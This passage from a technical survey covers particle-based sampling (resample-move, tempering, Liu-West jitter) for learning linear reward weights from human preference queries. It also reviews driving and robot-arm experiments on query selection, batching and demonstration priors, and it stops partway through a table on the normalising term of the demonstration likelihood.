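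He prefers to draw each proposal w′ from a Gaussian g with the particles' weighted mean and covariance, without regard to the particle's present position. Since a step and its reverse are no longer equally likely, the acceptance ratio needs a correction:

r = [p(w′) · g(w)] / [p(w) · g(w′)]

An accepted particle is now a fresh draw with no other link to its old position, so the acceptance rate is a much better measure of how many particles the move has renewed. After the first answer in the driving example, g has a mean of (0.575, 0.485) and a correlation of −0.78 between the two weights. Most proposals with a high weight on distance therefore have a lower weight on speed.

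The sampler must reject proposals that fall outside the unit ball, but the loss is moderate. Before the first answer, a Gaussian with the same covariance as the uniform prior puts 86 per cent of its draws inside the ball with two features and 73 per cent with eight. If the posterior later becomes narrow and concentrates against the surface, at most about one draw in six should fall outside, because the fitted mean shifts inwards. A more serious weakness is that the sampler may reject almost every proposal for a particle far out in a tail if the posterior falls off more slowly there than the Gaussian does. Mixing in some random-walk steps helps.

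Whatever proposal is used, some copies will not move. Chopin merges these, so three copies of a vector that are still in the same place become one particle with three times the weight of a single copy. The variance of the importance weights then shows the real state of the particles, and the program doesn't repeat calculations for identical vectors.

### How well it worked in Chopin's test

One of Chopin's tests closely resembles preference learning. He simulated 1,000 yes-or-no observations from a probit model, in which the probability of a yes is a smooth S-shaped function of a weighted sum of five variables. The variables correspond to ψ and their weights to w, and the probit curve has nearly the same shape as the Bradley-Terry curve.

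With 2,000 particles, each run took about a minute on a 500-megahertz computer. The estimated coefficients were within 0.07 of the true ones. The mean squared errors over ten runs were only a few millionths. That is too small to include the gap between the estimates and the true values, so the errors must measure how closely the runs agreed on the posterior mean. The acceptance rate was close to one from early on. Chopin notes that at that rate, the final particles are nearly independent draws from the posterior.

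The moves also became rarer as the data accumulated. Chopin proves that, once there are many observations, how much reweighting degrades the sample depends on the ratio of new observations to old ones. If 100 observations can follow the first 200 before the particles need moving, about 500 can follow the first 1,000. However, each move takes longer because it processes all the earlier data.

The pattern will differ slightly for a preference learner, because Chopin generated his variables at random, whereas a robot picks questions that change the posterior as much as possible. The early answers may each provide half a bit of information, which would trigger a move after every second answer. Later, the plausible reward weights become so similar that the person's inconsistency makes them hard to tell apart. Each answer then provides less information, so moves should become rarer here too.

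Chopin also found that particles from a flat prior can degenerate badly at the start, when the posterior changes most. He recommends starting from a posterior based on a few observations. A robot can do this by running an ordinary Metropolis chain for the first few answers, then switching to particles. His advice to shuffle the data is harder to apply, because each question depends on the answers before it.

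### Adding a surprising answer in stages

Sometimes a single answer causes most of the collapse. Suppose 980 of 1,000 particles give the person's answer a probability of 0.01, and the other 20 give it 0.99. Reweighting cuts the effective sample size to about 45. Resampling then produces about 33 copies of each of the 20 vectors, and the moves then have to make these copies distinct.

Tempering adds the answer gradually. It inserts intermediate distributions between the old posterior and the new one:

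p_β(w) ∝ p_old(w) · P(answer | w)^β

The exponent β rises from 0, where the answer has no effect, to 1, where it has its full effect. At each stage, the program reweights the samples, resamples them and moves them. Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra (2006), in *Sequential Monte Carlo samplers*, set out the general method for any sequence of distributions on the same space that are known up to a normalising constant. Tempering usually goes from the prior to the full posterior by raising the whole likelihood to the power β. A preference learner already has a sequence of posteriors, one per answer, but *Quasi-Newton Sequential Monte Carlo* (2022) points out that adding observations in batches doesn't guarantee smooth transitions. Tempering is useful when an answer changes the posterior abruptly.

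Fixing the stages in advance is risky. *On the Convergence of Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo Methods* (2013) warns that large gaps between them can make the importance weights extremely variable, so an automatic rule is preferable. Chopin, in *SMC samplers*, a set of lecture slides, suggests solving numerically for the step at which the effective sample size equals half the number of particles. In the example, this rule gives three stages:

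| β | Particles in the group that predicted the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.49 | 160 |
| 0.87 | 527 |
| 1 | 669 |

The first stage makes only eight copies of each of the 20 vectors, and the moves separate these before the program copies them again. The final share, 67 per cent, is the same as reweighting gives in a single step, but the 669 particles now have a chance to cover the region properly. This takes three moves instead of one, each evaluated against all past answers.

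Tempering makes the calculation more accurate, but it doesn't detect mistaken answers. If the model's error rate is set too low, a mistaken answer will move the particles more smoothly but still to the wrong place.

The framework of Del Moral and colleagues also allows steps other than Metropolis moves. In their 2002 report, Del Moral and Doucet complain that Chopin's sampler severely restricts how particles can explore the space, because it permits only Markov chain steps that leave a posterior in the sequence unchanged. This restriction seems minor for a linear reward with a uniform prior, because the posterior has a single peak. Their warning about leaving out resampling is more relevant. They say that annealed importance sampling, an earlier method that combines tempering and moves but never resamples, collapses when the sequence is too long.

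### Adding noise to the copies

Adding a little random noise to each copy, known as jitter, also separates them and takes less computation. It does not need past answers, but it makes the particles too spread out. If the noise's standard deviation is a tenth of the particles', each round increases the variance by 1 per cent. Fifty rounds would multiply the variance by 1.64 if the answers did not narrow it.

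The usual improvement comes from Liu and West (2001), in *Combined Parameter and State Estimation in Simulation-Based Filtering*. It first pulls every particle slightly towards the mean w̄, to make room for the noise:

w′ = a·w + (1 − a)·w̄ + u

Here a is slightly less than one, and u is Gaussian noise with covariance (1 − a²)·V. Moving the particles toward their mean reduces their covariance from V to a²V, and adding the noise restores it to V. With a = 0.995, each particle moves half a per cent of the way to the mean, and the noise again has a tenth of the particles' standard deviation.

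The mean and covariance are now correct on average, but the shape of the distribution isn't. Each round makes the particles more Gaussian, whatever the person has answered. After 50 rounds with a = 0.995, the jitter alone would cut any skewness by about half. Reward posteriors are often skewed, because many concentrate near the surface of the ball.

The surface causes a second problem, which is that noise can push particles out of the ball. The pull towards the mean can't, since the ball is convex. Moving these particles back to the surface would pile them up there. Giving them an importance weight of zero is consistent with the prior but leaves too few particles near the surface, because noise carries some out of the ball and brings none in.

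Both faults can be corrected with extra computation. One can reweight each jittered particle by the posterior density divided by the density from which the jitter drew it. The second density is an average over all the particles, so the work grows with the square of the number of particles, according to Del Moral and Doucet. For 1,000 particles, that is about a million terms. Alternatively, the program can treat plain random noise as a Metropolis proposal and accept or reject it, which turns jitter into resample-move. Either correction needs the full posterior density, and hence the past answers, so jitter no longer saves that work.

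Jitter makes more sense in the problems Liu and West had in mind, where fixed parameters and changing states are both unknown. *SMC2* explains that in most such models the likelihood of the parameters has no tractable formula, so an exact move takes a lot of computation. The likelihood for a linear reward with Bradley-Terry answers has a simple formula. With 50 answers, checking a proposal takes only 50 dot products, so there is little reason to accept the distortion that jitter introduces.

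### A complete algorithm

A preference learner starts with 1,000 vectors drawn uniformly from the unit ball, each with an importance weight of 1/1,000, and an empty list of answers. It scores the candidate queries, asks the best one, and does the following after each answer:

1. Reweight. Store the answer and its ψ. Multiply each importance weight by the probability of the answer under that particle, update the particle's stored log-density, and normalise the importance weights.
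2. Test. Compute the effective sample size. If it is at least 500, go to step 5. If the newest answer has reduced it to below about 100, undo the reweighting and add the answer in stages, with steps 3 and 4 at each stage.
3. Resample. Compute the weighted mean and covariance first, then resample systematically and make all the importance weights equal.
4. Move. Give each particle several Metropolis steps against all the stored answers, or against the tempered posterior if the newest answer is only partly included. Reject every proposal outside the ball. Record the acceptance rate and the number of distinct vectors.
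5. Score queries. Compute the information gain of each candidate with the current particles and importance weights, and ask the best one.

The thresholds are rules of thumb. The covariance in step 3 comes from the same particles that step 4 moves, so the moves don't leave the posterior exactly unchanged. This error shrinks as the number of particles grows.

### What it costs

This comparison assumes 50 questions and 1,000 particles, and measures computation by counting each evaluation of one weight vector against one answer. The alternative to particles is a Metropolis chain that restarts after every answer and runs for 4,100 steps, which yields 1,000 samples as before. Both methods store the density of the current point. If each answer provides half a bit of information, the particles need a move after every second answer, or 25 moves in all. If moves become less frequent as answers accumulate,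 for example because one is needed only when the number of answers has grown by half, eight are enough.

| Method | Evaluations for 50 answers |
|---|---|
| New chain after every answer | 5.2 million |
| Particles, 25 moves of five steps | 3.3 million |
| Particles, 25 moves of one step | 0.70 million |
| Particles, eight moves of five steps | 0.63 million |
| Reweighting only | 0.05 million |

With 25 moves, the two methods break even at about eight steps per move, but the table doesn't compare them at equal accuracy. If neighbouring positions in a random walk have a correlation of 0.9, two copies of the same vector still have a correlation of about 0.35 after five steps each. Getting nearly independent particles would take more steps, unless Chopin's proposal has a high acceptance rate.

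All of these totals are tiny compared with the computation needed to score queries. The stronger argument for particles is that a computer can move them all at once. The repeated chains take 205,000 steps, run one after another within each chain, while 25 moves of five steps take 125 rounds, each of which moves every particle one step. Chopin makes a similar point about dividing the particles between processors.

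Gilks and Berzuini considered MCMC too slow for problems with a large number of posteriors. Fifty posteriors over a few reward weights are few enough for MCMC, since the repeated chains need only 5.2 million fast evaluations. For a typical linear reward, resample-move is worth the extra code mainly if the robot must react immediately or each evaluation is slow.

### A robot that tracks its student's beliefs

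The closed-loop teaching system of Lee and colleagues uses particles with real people, but the robot is the teacher rather than the learner. The particles represent what the student may believe about the robot's reward weights, and the robot uses them to decide what to demonstrate next.

In one task, a package-delivery robot has reward weights proportional to −3 for mud, 3.5 for recharging and −1 for each action. If the robot takes two extra actions to avoid some mud, the student can infer that mud is at least twice as bad as an action. This inference defines a plane through the origin in the space of reward weights, with consistent beliefs on one side. A wrong test answer also defines a plane, from which the robot learns what the student has misunderstood.

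All the particles lie on the unit sphere, which fixes the length of w and excludes a reward of zero everywhere. Each demonstration multiplies the importance weights by a function that is constant on the side of the plane consistent with the demonstration and falls exponentially with distance from the plane on the other side. This function has the same shape as the surrogate likelihood min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), restricted to the sphere.

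When the effective sample size drops below a threshold, the filter uses KLD resampling, which also adapts the number of particles. To find demonstrations that address different misunderstandings, the robot applies systematic resampling to a copy of the particles and then greedily picks a few that are far apart. The largest distance from any particle in the copy to its nearest pick is at most twice what the best choice of picks would give.

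A student may answer a test as if an earlier lesson had never happened. If almost all the particles then lie far on the wrong side of the new plane, the total importance weight falls below the threshold and the filter resets. Earlier versions of the teaching method modelled the student as an exact reasoner and handled such contradictions poorly.

A preference learner should use the same warning sign but not necessarily the reset. A student's beliefs change, so old evidence may no longer apply. A preference learner assumes that the person's reward weights are fixed, and if they are, the old answers remain valid. The program already stores these answers for its moves, so it can run a fresh Metropolis chain on all of them and replace the particles with the result.

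Lee and colleagues tested the system online with 206 participants and kept 204, 68 in each of three groups. One group saw demonstrations chosen in advance. A second also took tests and received corrections, and the third received extra demonstrations and tests until they understood each point. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same for all groups, 11 in the delivery task and 22 in a harder task with a skateboard. Everyone then predicted the robot's path in new environments.

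| Group | Average regret of the predictions |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| With tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| With tests, corrections and extra teaching | 0.24 |

The full system reduced regret, the reward lost compared with the best path, by 43 per cent relative to demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Most of the benefit came from the skateboard task, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ detectably between the groups.

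These results support the teaching loop as a whole. The study can't show how much the particle filter, its resampling or its reset contributed, because the groups received different amounts of feedback and extra teaching, and no group had the same lessons with a different belief model. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* reuses the filter, but only to prepare a fixed curriculum for all participants. Its study found that people whose reasoning resembled inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from observed behaviour) predicted the robot best, so it seems reasonable to model at least those people's beliefs as a distribution over reward weights.

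## What have experiments in driving and manipulation shown?

Five papers published between 2017 and 2024 tested preference queries for linear rewards in driving and manipulation tasks. The experiments used some form of Metropolis sampler to draw reward weights and did not carry particles over from one answer to the next. Studies from 2026 have moved beyond this setup by starting a robot arm from an informed prior or replacing the linear reward with a neural network. But the query objectives and the sampler described so far come largely from the five earlier papers.

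The experiments give good reasons to choose questions actively, to prefer information gain to volume removal, and to ask in batches when computation is slow. They provide hardly any evidence on how many samples a robot needs.

### The first driving study

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues simulated a car that shares the road with other moving agents. Their algorithm synthesised each query by optimising the car's control inputs, subject to the car's dynamics, to produce two new trajectories. It converged to the desired reward faster than approaches that did not choose queries actively and approaches that did not synthesise them. They also ran a user study. Bıyık and Sadigh later found that different people's driving preferences were very close to each other, which they describe as consistent with the 2017 results.

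Synthesis does not need a good pool of trajectories, but the optimisation is difficult. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulated driving task, a trajectory consists of five pairs of steering and acceleration values, so a query of two trajectories has 20 numbers to optimise, not counting the starting state. The objective also has local optima. In some later experiments, the robot learned less from synthesised queries than from queries drawn from a large random pool, so the advantage of synthesis in 2017 does not extend to every task.

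### Asking ten questions at a time

When queries are asked in batches, the person doesn't have to wait for a new sampling chain and a new query search after every answer. In Bıyık and Sadigh's version, the algorithm scores its pool of trajectory pairs once per round, keeps the 200 highest-scoring pairs, and picks ten of them to ask about before the next update.

The ten highest-scoring queries make a poor batch because many of them are nearly the same. Suppose queries A and B compare almost identical pairs of drives and score 0.30 each, while C tests a different feature and scores 0.20. If the batch has room for two, taking A and B uses both questions on the same issue. Bıyık and Sadigh tried three rules that spread the batch out, measuring similarity by the distance between feature differences ψ:

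- Medoid selection sorts the 200 queries into ten clusters and takes the most central query of each.
- Boundary medoid selection first discards every query inside the convex hull of the 200, and then clusters the ones on its surface.
- Successive elimination finds the two most similar queries, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten remain.

In the example, successive elimination would drop A or B first, so C would stay in the batch.

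The first experiment compared the rules on a linear dynamical system whose control inputs are themselves the features, so the algorithm can produce any combination of features within the allowed range. Over ten runs with noisy simulated answers, asking one question at a time gave the highest alignment for a given number of questions. Successive elimination came next on average, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and the top-ten rule, with random questions last.

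All three diversity rules beat the top-ten rule (p < 0.05), and successive elimination beat medoid selection (also p < 0.05). These p-values are probably somewhat too small, because the tests pooled alignment values from nine points along each of the ten runs, and values from the same run are not independent.

The experiments then simulated five robotics tasks: driving, landing a spacecraft, getting a car up a hill, swimming, and tossing an object towards baskets. The table gives the average time to generate a question, with batches chosen by successive elimination.

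| Task | Features | One at a time (seconds per question) | Batches of ten (seconds per question) | One whole batch (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 4 | 79.2 | 5.5 | 55 |
| Lunar landing | 6 | 177.4 | 4.1 | 41 |
| Mountain car | 3 | 96.4 | 3.8 | 38 |
| Swimming | 3 | 188.9 | 4.1 | 41 |
| Tossing | 4 | 149.3 | 3.9 | 39 |

Bıyık and Sadigh report alignment only as learning curves. The curves for the batch rules are hard to tell apart except in the mountain car and tossing tasks, where successive elimination did best. The one-at-a-time method did poorly in lunar landing and tossing, even though it updates after every answer. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that its solver stopped at poor local optima, a problem that the batch methods avoid by searching a pool of candidate queries.

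The solver is a more likely cause of this failure than a badly mixed chain, because the batch methods used the same sampler and did not fail in the same way. Bad mixing could also have caused it, particularly in lunar landing, which has the most features.

### Where the time saving comes from

Batches cut the time per question by a factor of 14 in driving and 46 in swimming. Part of this saving comes from searching a fixed pool instead of synthesising trajectories. Searching the same pool for one question at a time would take at most about as long per question as a whole batch does in the last column of the table. The pool therefore saves a factor of at least 1.4 in driving and 4.6 in swimming, and asking ten questions per update accounts for the remaining factor of about ten. The choice of batch rule makes almost no difference to the time, and in driving the simple top-ten rule took 5.4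 seconds per question.

Computing time determines whether a long study with real people is feasible. Generating 150 driving questions one at a time would take 3.3 hours, compared with 14 minutes in batches. Bıyık and Sadigh asked ten people 150 questions in each of two tasks, driving and tossing, using successive elimination to choose the questions. They judged that 70 questions were enough for safe and sensible driving and that tossing had reasonably converged after 100.

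The study did not compare the procedure with another method, and the true weights were unknown, so it shows that the procedure works with people but not that it is efficient. It also shows that the posterior can pick up individual differences. Eight of the ten drivers had conventional preferences. Of the other two, one preferred hitting another car to leaving the road, and one regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. The posterior remained wider for these two.

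In the tossing task, three people preferred the red basket and most of the others preferred the green one. Some participants didn't know how to compare throws that landed between the baskets, and their posteriors were wider. This is encouraging because the samples should be more spread out for people who find it hard to answer consistently.

### Information gain with simulated users

The 2018 batch method used volume removal. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues compared this objective with information gain on four tasks: driving, tossing, a linear system, and reaching with a Fetch robot, which has an arm on a mobile base. For each task they simulated 100 people, each with a reward vector drawn at random from the surface of the unit ball. The learner used 100 samples from a Metropolis-Hastings chain and searched 500,000 candidate queries.

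Information gain gave higher alignment for the same number of questions in all four tasks, with or without the "About Equal" answer. It again gave higher alignment in three of the tasks when queries were optimised over continuous control inputs instead of chosen from a pool, so the result doesn't depend on which pairs of trajectories were in the pool.

Bıyık and colleagues define alignment differently from Bıyık and Sadigh, so values can't be compared across the two papers. Bıyık and Sadigh take the cosine between the true weights and the mean of the samples. Bıyık and colleagues compute the cosine for each sample and then average. In the driving example with four samples, if the true weights are (0.6, 0.8), the first definition gives 0.98 and the second gives 0.66. The second is much lower because it also penalises the spread of the samples.

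The table also gives the average number of wrong answers per simulated person, where a wrong answer means picking the trajectory with the lower reward.

| Task | Volume removal | Information gain | Volume removal, with "About Equal" | Information gain, with "About Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Tossing | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
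| Fetch reaching | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Information gain reduced wrong answers by 31 to 53 per cent when the person had to choose a trajectory, with the largest reduction among the early questions. When "About Equal" was also an option, simulated people chose it 6 to 9 times under information gain and about 11 times under volume removal.

The "About Equal" answers are also informative. When the learner discarded them, it learned more slowly in driving, tossing and reaching, though there was little difference in the linear system. In another test, each simulated person had a different threshold for noticing a difference, and the learner assumed only that the threshold was not negative. Offering "About Equal" still led to faster learning than forcing a choice.

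Their tests of the stopping rule are less informative. The rule ended the questioning near the point where the total information gained, minus a penalty for the questions asked, was highest. But they set the penalty by first simulating 100 people and finding the value that would end the questioning once alignment had levelled off. Measuring alignment requires the true weights, so a robot working with a real person could not set the penalty this way for that person.

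### Information gain with real people

The wrong-answer counts are partly circular because information gain avoids questions that the answer model predicts people will get wrong, and in the simulations the same model produced the wrong answers. Bıyık and colleagues' user study avoids this problem because people answered the questions. They recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task in random order, half from each objective, without knowing which objective had produced each question.

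After every question, participants rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart. They rated the information gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced more pairs that people could not distinguish, and this difference was significant in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005).

In those two tasks, participants ended by comparing the trajectories optimised for each set of learned weights. They significantly preferred the one based on weights learned using information gain (p < 0.05). Because this comparison depends on people's judgements, it is the best evidence in the five papers that the choice of objective affects what the robot does.

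The evidence from the real robot, a Fetch, is narrower and shows only that the questions were easier. Participants did not compare final trajectories because planning an optimal arm motion would have taken too long. The researchers also removed one of the four features and had the arm move directly to its final position.

The researchers first asked all participants to rank the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. People who hadn't done this might be less consistent. The results may also not apply to programs that score volume removal with the surrogate likelihood, because the paper's formulas use a proper answer model.

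### A better rule for choosing a batch

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) returned to batches and replaced volume removal with information gain. Ideally, the algorithm would pick the ten queries whose answers are jointly most informative. But a shortlist of 200 queries contains about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ batches of ten, and scoring each batch would involve 1,024 possible combinations of answers.

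They instead used a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours sets of dissimilar items. Each query has a score q, its information gain, and each pair of queries has a similarity s between 0 and 1, which falls as the distance between their feature differences grows. The probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of a matrix that combines the scores and the similarities. For a batch of two, in the simplest case, this gives

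P(both queries) ∝ q₁² · q₂² · (1 − s²)

Suppose A, B and C have scores of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. A and B have a similarity of 0.95, and A and C have a similarity of 0.2. The value is then 0.0008 for A and B and 0.0035 for A and C, so the second batch is more than four times as probable, even though C has a lower score than B.

The algorithm looks for the most probable set of ten queries, but finding it exactly is NP-hard, so it builds a set greedily, starting with one query and repeatedly adding whichever one increases the determinant most. The researchers also developed a slower method with a better guarantee. In small tests, it matched or beat the greedy method in 93 per cent of cases with batches of three and 97 per cent with batches of 20, but it took too much computation for large batches.

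The experiments were larger than in 2018. For each of five tasks, Biyik and colleagues simulated 100 people with random reward weights. Each person answered 60 questions, or 90 in the lunar landing task. They summarised each learning curve by the area under it, which gives one value per simulated person and avoids the earlier problem of pooling dependent measurements. Besides alignment, they measured how well the learned reward predicted answers to unseen comparisons.

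The determinantal method beat every other batch rule in four tasks (p < 0.005), while successive elimination did best in lunar landing. In the same four tasks, the determinantal method also beat simulated annealing, a general search method applied to the joint information of the whole batch. Simulated annealing had only as much time as the slowest batch rule, so a longer search might have found better batches.

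Generating questions in batches took about 3 to 4 seconds per question. Generating them one at a time took 36 seconds per question in driving, 46 in tossing, 69 in lunar landing and 146 in swimming. For the Fetch arm, generating questions took so long that the researchers left the one-at-a-time method out of that task. The one-at-a-time method also performed poorly in lunar landing and tossing.

They also plotted learning against time for the first four minutes, and batches did clearly better. At the measured rates, four minutes of computing produces about 7 driving questions one at a time or roughly 70 in batches. A real person also needs time to watch the trajectories and decide. If an answer takes 20 seconds, each driving question takes about 56 seconds one at a time and 23 seconds in a batch, so batches are 2.4 times as fast instead of about 11.

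In driving experiments, Biyik and colleagues found that larger batches took less time per question but needed more questions. They suggest starting with small batches and increasing the size later, because the first answers are the most informative, but they left this for future work.

The 2024 paper does not test the determinantal method on people. Its user study is the one from 2018, in which ten people answered batches chosen by successive elimination and volume removal. The paper adds that the researchers told participants to drive safely and efficiently, which probably explains some of the similarity between their driving preferences.

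### Preferences that change during a drive

A driver who normally leaves plenty of room may become more aggressive after another car cuts in. A learner that assumes fixed reward weights treats the resulting change in the driver's answers as noise. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues tried to learn how such preferences change in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (2019).

A hierarchical query starts with a short demonstration of a traffic situation, meant to put the person in a certain mood. The person then makes two comparisons, and the second pair of trajectories continues from the option they picked in the first. In the model, the person has two modes, such as cooperative and competitive driving, each with its own reward weights. A third weight vector determines how the latest events on the road affect the chance of being in each mode. With five features, the learner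 must estimate 15 weights.

Because the person's mode is unknown, the probability of an answer is a sum over both modes, and its logarithm is no longer concave. Basu and colleagues give this as their reason for using Metropolis-Hastings. Swapping the labels of the two modes leaves every answer probability unchanged, so they impose an order on the modes to keep the sampler from switching the labels.

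A driving experiment used five simulated drivers who answered without error, with queries chosen from a pool of 10,000. Active selection learned one of the two modes faster than random selection. With noisy answers, the learner still approached the true weights but was slow to learn how events affect the driver's mode. The learning curves extend to 600 queries without errors and 2,000 with them. Each query contains two comparisons, so 2,000 queries would require 4,000 judgements, more than any real person would give without a much better starting point.

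In the user study, learning for each of the ten participants started from the same general posterior, which had been learned from 50 hierarchical queries. Participants then rated how much they would like to ride in cars driven according to different reward weights. They rated the learned weights significantly higher than randomly altered versions.

However, the two modes were almost the same. For each person, the average reward under the two sets of weights differed by only 6 to 12 per cent, and ratings did not depend significantly on the mode. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving allows little variation and that a simulator may not make people angry or frustrated. The shared starting point could also have made the modes more similar. Since participants never rated a car with a single fixed reward, the study can't show whether modelling two modes is worth the extra questions.

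### The limits of simulated users

Most comparisons between methods rely on simulated people. In Bıyık and Sadigh's five robotics tasks and in all the 2024 simulations, these people made no mistakes. The main drawback of a difficult question is that real people are more likely to answer it wrongly, so these tests make any method that selects nearly identical trajectories for comparison look better than it should.

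Simulated people usually make mistakes according to the model that the robot assumes, so wrong answers are common only when the two options have similar rewards. These simulations can't measure how much worse a learner performs when real people's errors follow a different pattern.

In a few tests, the learner's assumptions don't match the simulated people. The learner in the 2024 paper assumed noisy answers although the simulated people made no errors, a mismatch that should be fairly harmless. Basu and colleagues' learner initially assumed that both modes were equally likely, but their simulated drivers spent different amounts of time in each. It still learned both sets of weights, and it learned a mode faster when the driver was in it more often. None of the papers simulates people who make more errors on easy questions than the model predicts.

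Random reward weights are also a poor match for real people. If the weights are drawn uniformly from the surface of the ball, half of the simulated drivers want to be closer to other cars, all else being equal. The user studies found that real drivers differ much less. Averaging over random weights is a fair way to compare general-purpose learners, but it does not predict how many questions a typical driver would need to answer.

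### The settings, and what the studies left untested

The table summarises the four later papers. The question counts are for real people in the first two rows and for simulated people in the others.

| Study | Tasks (number of features) | Sampler | Samples | Questions | Seconds per question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018 | Driving (4), lunar landing (6), mountain car (3), swimming (3), tossing (4) | Adaptive Metropolis | 1,000 | 150 per task | 4–6 in batches, 79–189 singly | Batches are much faster; successive elimination is the best batch rule on average |
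| Bıyık and colleagues, 2019 | Driving (4), tossing (4), Fetch reaching (4, or 3 with people) | Metropolis-Hastings | 100 | 15 per objective | Not given | Information gain learns faster and asks easier questions |
| Basu and colleagues, 2019 | Driving (5 in each of two modes) | Metropolis-Hastings | Not given | Up to 600, or 2,000 with noise | Not given | Learns two modes in simulation, but people's modes are nearly alike |
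| Biyik and colleagues, 2024 | Fetch reaching (4), driving (4), tossing (4), lunar landing (6), swimming (3) | Adaptive Metropolis | 1,000 | 60, or 90 for lunar landing | 3–4 in batches, 36–146 singly | The determinantal method is the best batch rule in four of five tasks |

These papers test query objectives and batch rules. None varies the number of samples or reports a check on the Markov chain, such as its acceptance rate, its autocorrelation or the agreement between several chains. Comparing the papers doesn't show how the number of samples affects the results, because those using 100 samples also differ from those using 1,000 in their objectives, simulated people and measures of alignment.

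Some indirect evidence suggests that a robot can choose useful queries with few samples. The 2019 comparison used only 100 samples, in tasks with about four features, and found clear differences between the two objectives. So 100 samples were enough for information gain to be useful in those tasks, although more might have improved it.

The number of samples also affects the case for batches. Scoring the pool with 1,000 samples takes 500 million evaluations, or 50 million per question in batches of ten. Choosing one question at a time with 100 samples also takes 50 million evaluations per question, and each choice can use the latest answer. This requires ten times as many sampler runs, but each run can be shorter because it supplies fewer samples. No paper compares these two approaches. If 100 samples are nearly as good as 1,000, asking one question at a time from a pool could be better for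 a single user.

Long series of questions are almost untested too. The longest series with real people had 150 questions, and only Basu and colleagues' simulations had several hundred. Their algorithm was slow to learn how events change a driver's mode. Without diagnostics, one can't tell whether the answers contained little information about this or the chain explored the 15-dimensional posterior poorly.

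The experiments also did not test reweighting or resample-move, because none of these learners used them. A direct test would give the same simulated people and the same pool of queries to learners with 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 samples, some from new chains and some from particles. Researchers could then compare each learner's predicted answers with those from a very long chain, and see when the errors begin to change which query it selects.

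## How does a prior built from demonstrations change the sampling?

Most of the learners in those experiments started from a uniform prior and needed to ask several questions to estimate even roughly what the person wanted. If the person can demonstrate the task, the robot can start from a much better prior. Demonstrations add one more likelihood to the reward posterior, but this likelihood contains a term that does not cancel in the Metropolis ratio.

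### Demonstrations as an extra likelihood

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, assume that people are more likely to demonstrate trajectories with higher rewards:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β w·Φ(ξ))

Here β is a rationality coefficient, which sets how reliably the person demonstrates good trajectories. If K demonstrations are independent given w, their likelihoods multiply. With a uniform prior over the unit ball, the distribution before the first question is

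p₀(w) ∝ exp(β w·[Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξ_K)])

Each answer then multiplies this distribution by a Bradley-Terry factor, as before. In this form the demonstrations add almost no computation to sampling, because a program can sum their features once and then needs one extra dot product per Metropolis step.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* uses the same formula and proves that demonstrations should come before questions. Demonstrations carry the same information about w whenever the person gives them, because the robot does not choose them. But the robot chooses better questions if it has already seen the demonstrations.

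The proof is sound for one question. For several, it assumes that greedily chosen questions are together at least as informative as the ones the robot would have asked without the demonstrations, which greedy selection does not guarantee. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first gave consistently but only slightly higher alignment, while leaving it out lowered alignment far more.

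### What one demonstration saved

Palan and colleagues simulated driving, lunar landing and reaching with a Fetch arm, using volume removal to choose the questions. With one demonstration and ten questions, the learner reached an alignment that took 30 questions in driving, 35 in lunar landing and 20 in reaching without a demonstration. The exact savings are uncertain because each condition had only eight runs and each task had only one hand-tuned set of true weights.

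Three demonstrations were better than one in lunar landing and early in driving. In the reaching task, three were worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of producing good demonstrations for the arm.

Fifteen people also trained a real Fetch robot with two systems. One system learned from five demonstrations alone, and the other from one demonstration and 15 questions. Participants significantly preferred the second system, both for how the robot performed and for future use (p = 0.02 for each). They did not rate it as significantly easier, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

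In another variant, iterated correction, the person ranks the demonstration against two new trajectories, and their favourite takes the demonstration's place in the next question. In driving, when the initial demonstration was poor, ten such questions worked better than 25 ordinary ones.

### The term that does not cancel

The proportionality sign in the demonstration model hides a term that depends on w. The probabilities of all possible trajectories must add up to one, so the full likelihood is

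P(ξ | w) = exp(β w·Φ(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·Φ(ξ′)) dξ′

The integral in the denominator of the demonstration likelihood covers every trajectory the person could have shown. The likelihood of a preference answer has the same kind of denominator, but with only two terms. If a robot could move in just two ways, a demonstration would be an ordinary Bradley-Terry answer. A real arm can move in infinitely many ways, and the integral has no closed form.

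With K demonstrations, the Metropolis ratio for a move from w to w′ is

r = [p(w′)/p(w)] · exp(β (w′ − w)·ΣΦ(ξᵢ)) · [Z(w)/Z(w′)]ᴷ

where p now stands for the prior multiplied by the probabilities of any preference answers. The posterior's own constant Z still cancels, but the last factor remains. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable. It does at least keep a single peak when the reward is linear and the prior uniform, because log Z(w) is a convex function of w and enters the log-posterior with a minus sign.

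The formula for p₀ leaves out Z(w). To see the effect, suppose only three drives are possible, with distance and speed features of (2,3), (1,4) and (0,5). The person demonstrates the first, and β is 1. The table shows how the demonstration divides probability among the four reward vectors of the driving example. Its last column replaces Z(w) with the largest value of exp(β w·Φ) among the three drives.

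| Reward weights w | Exact | Without Z(w) | With the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
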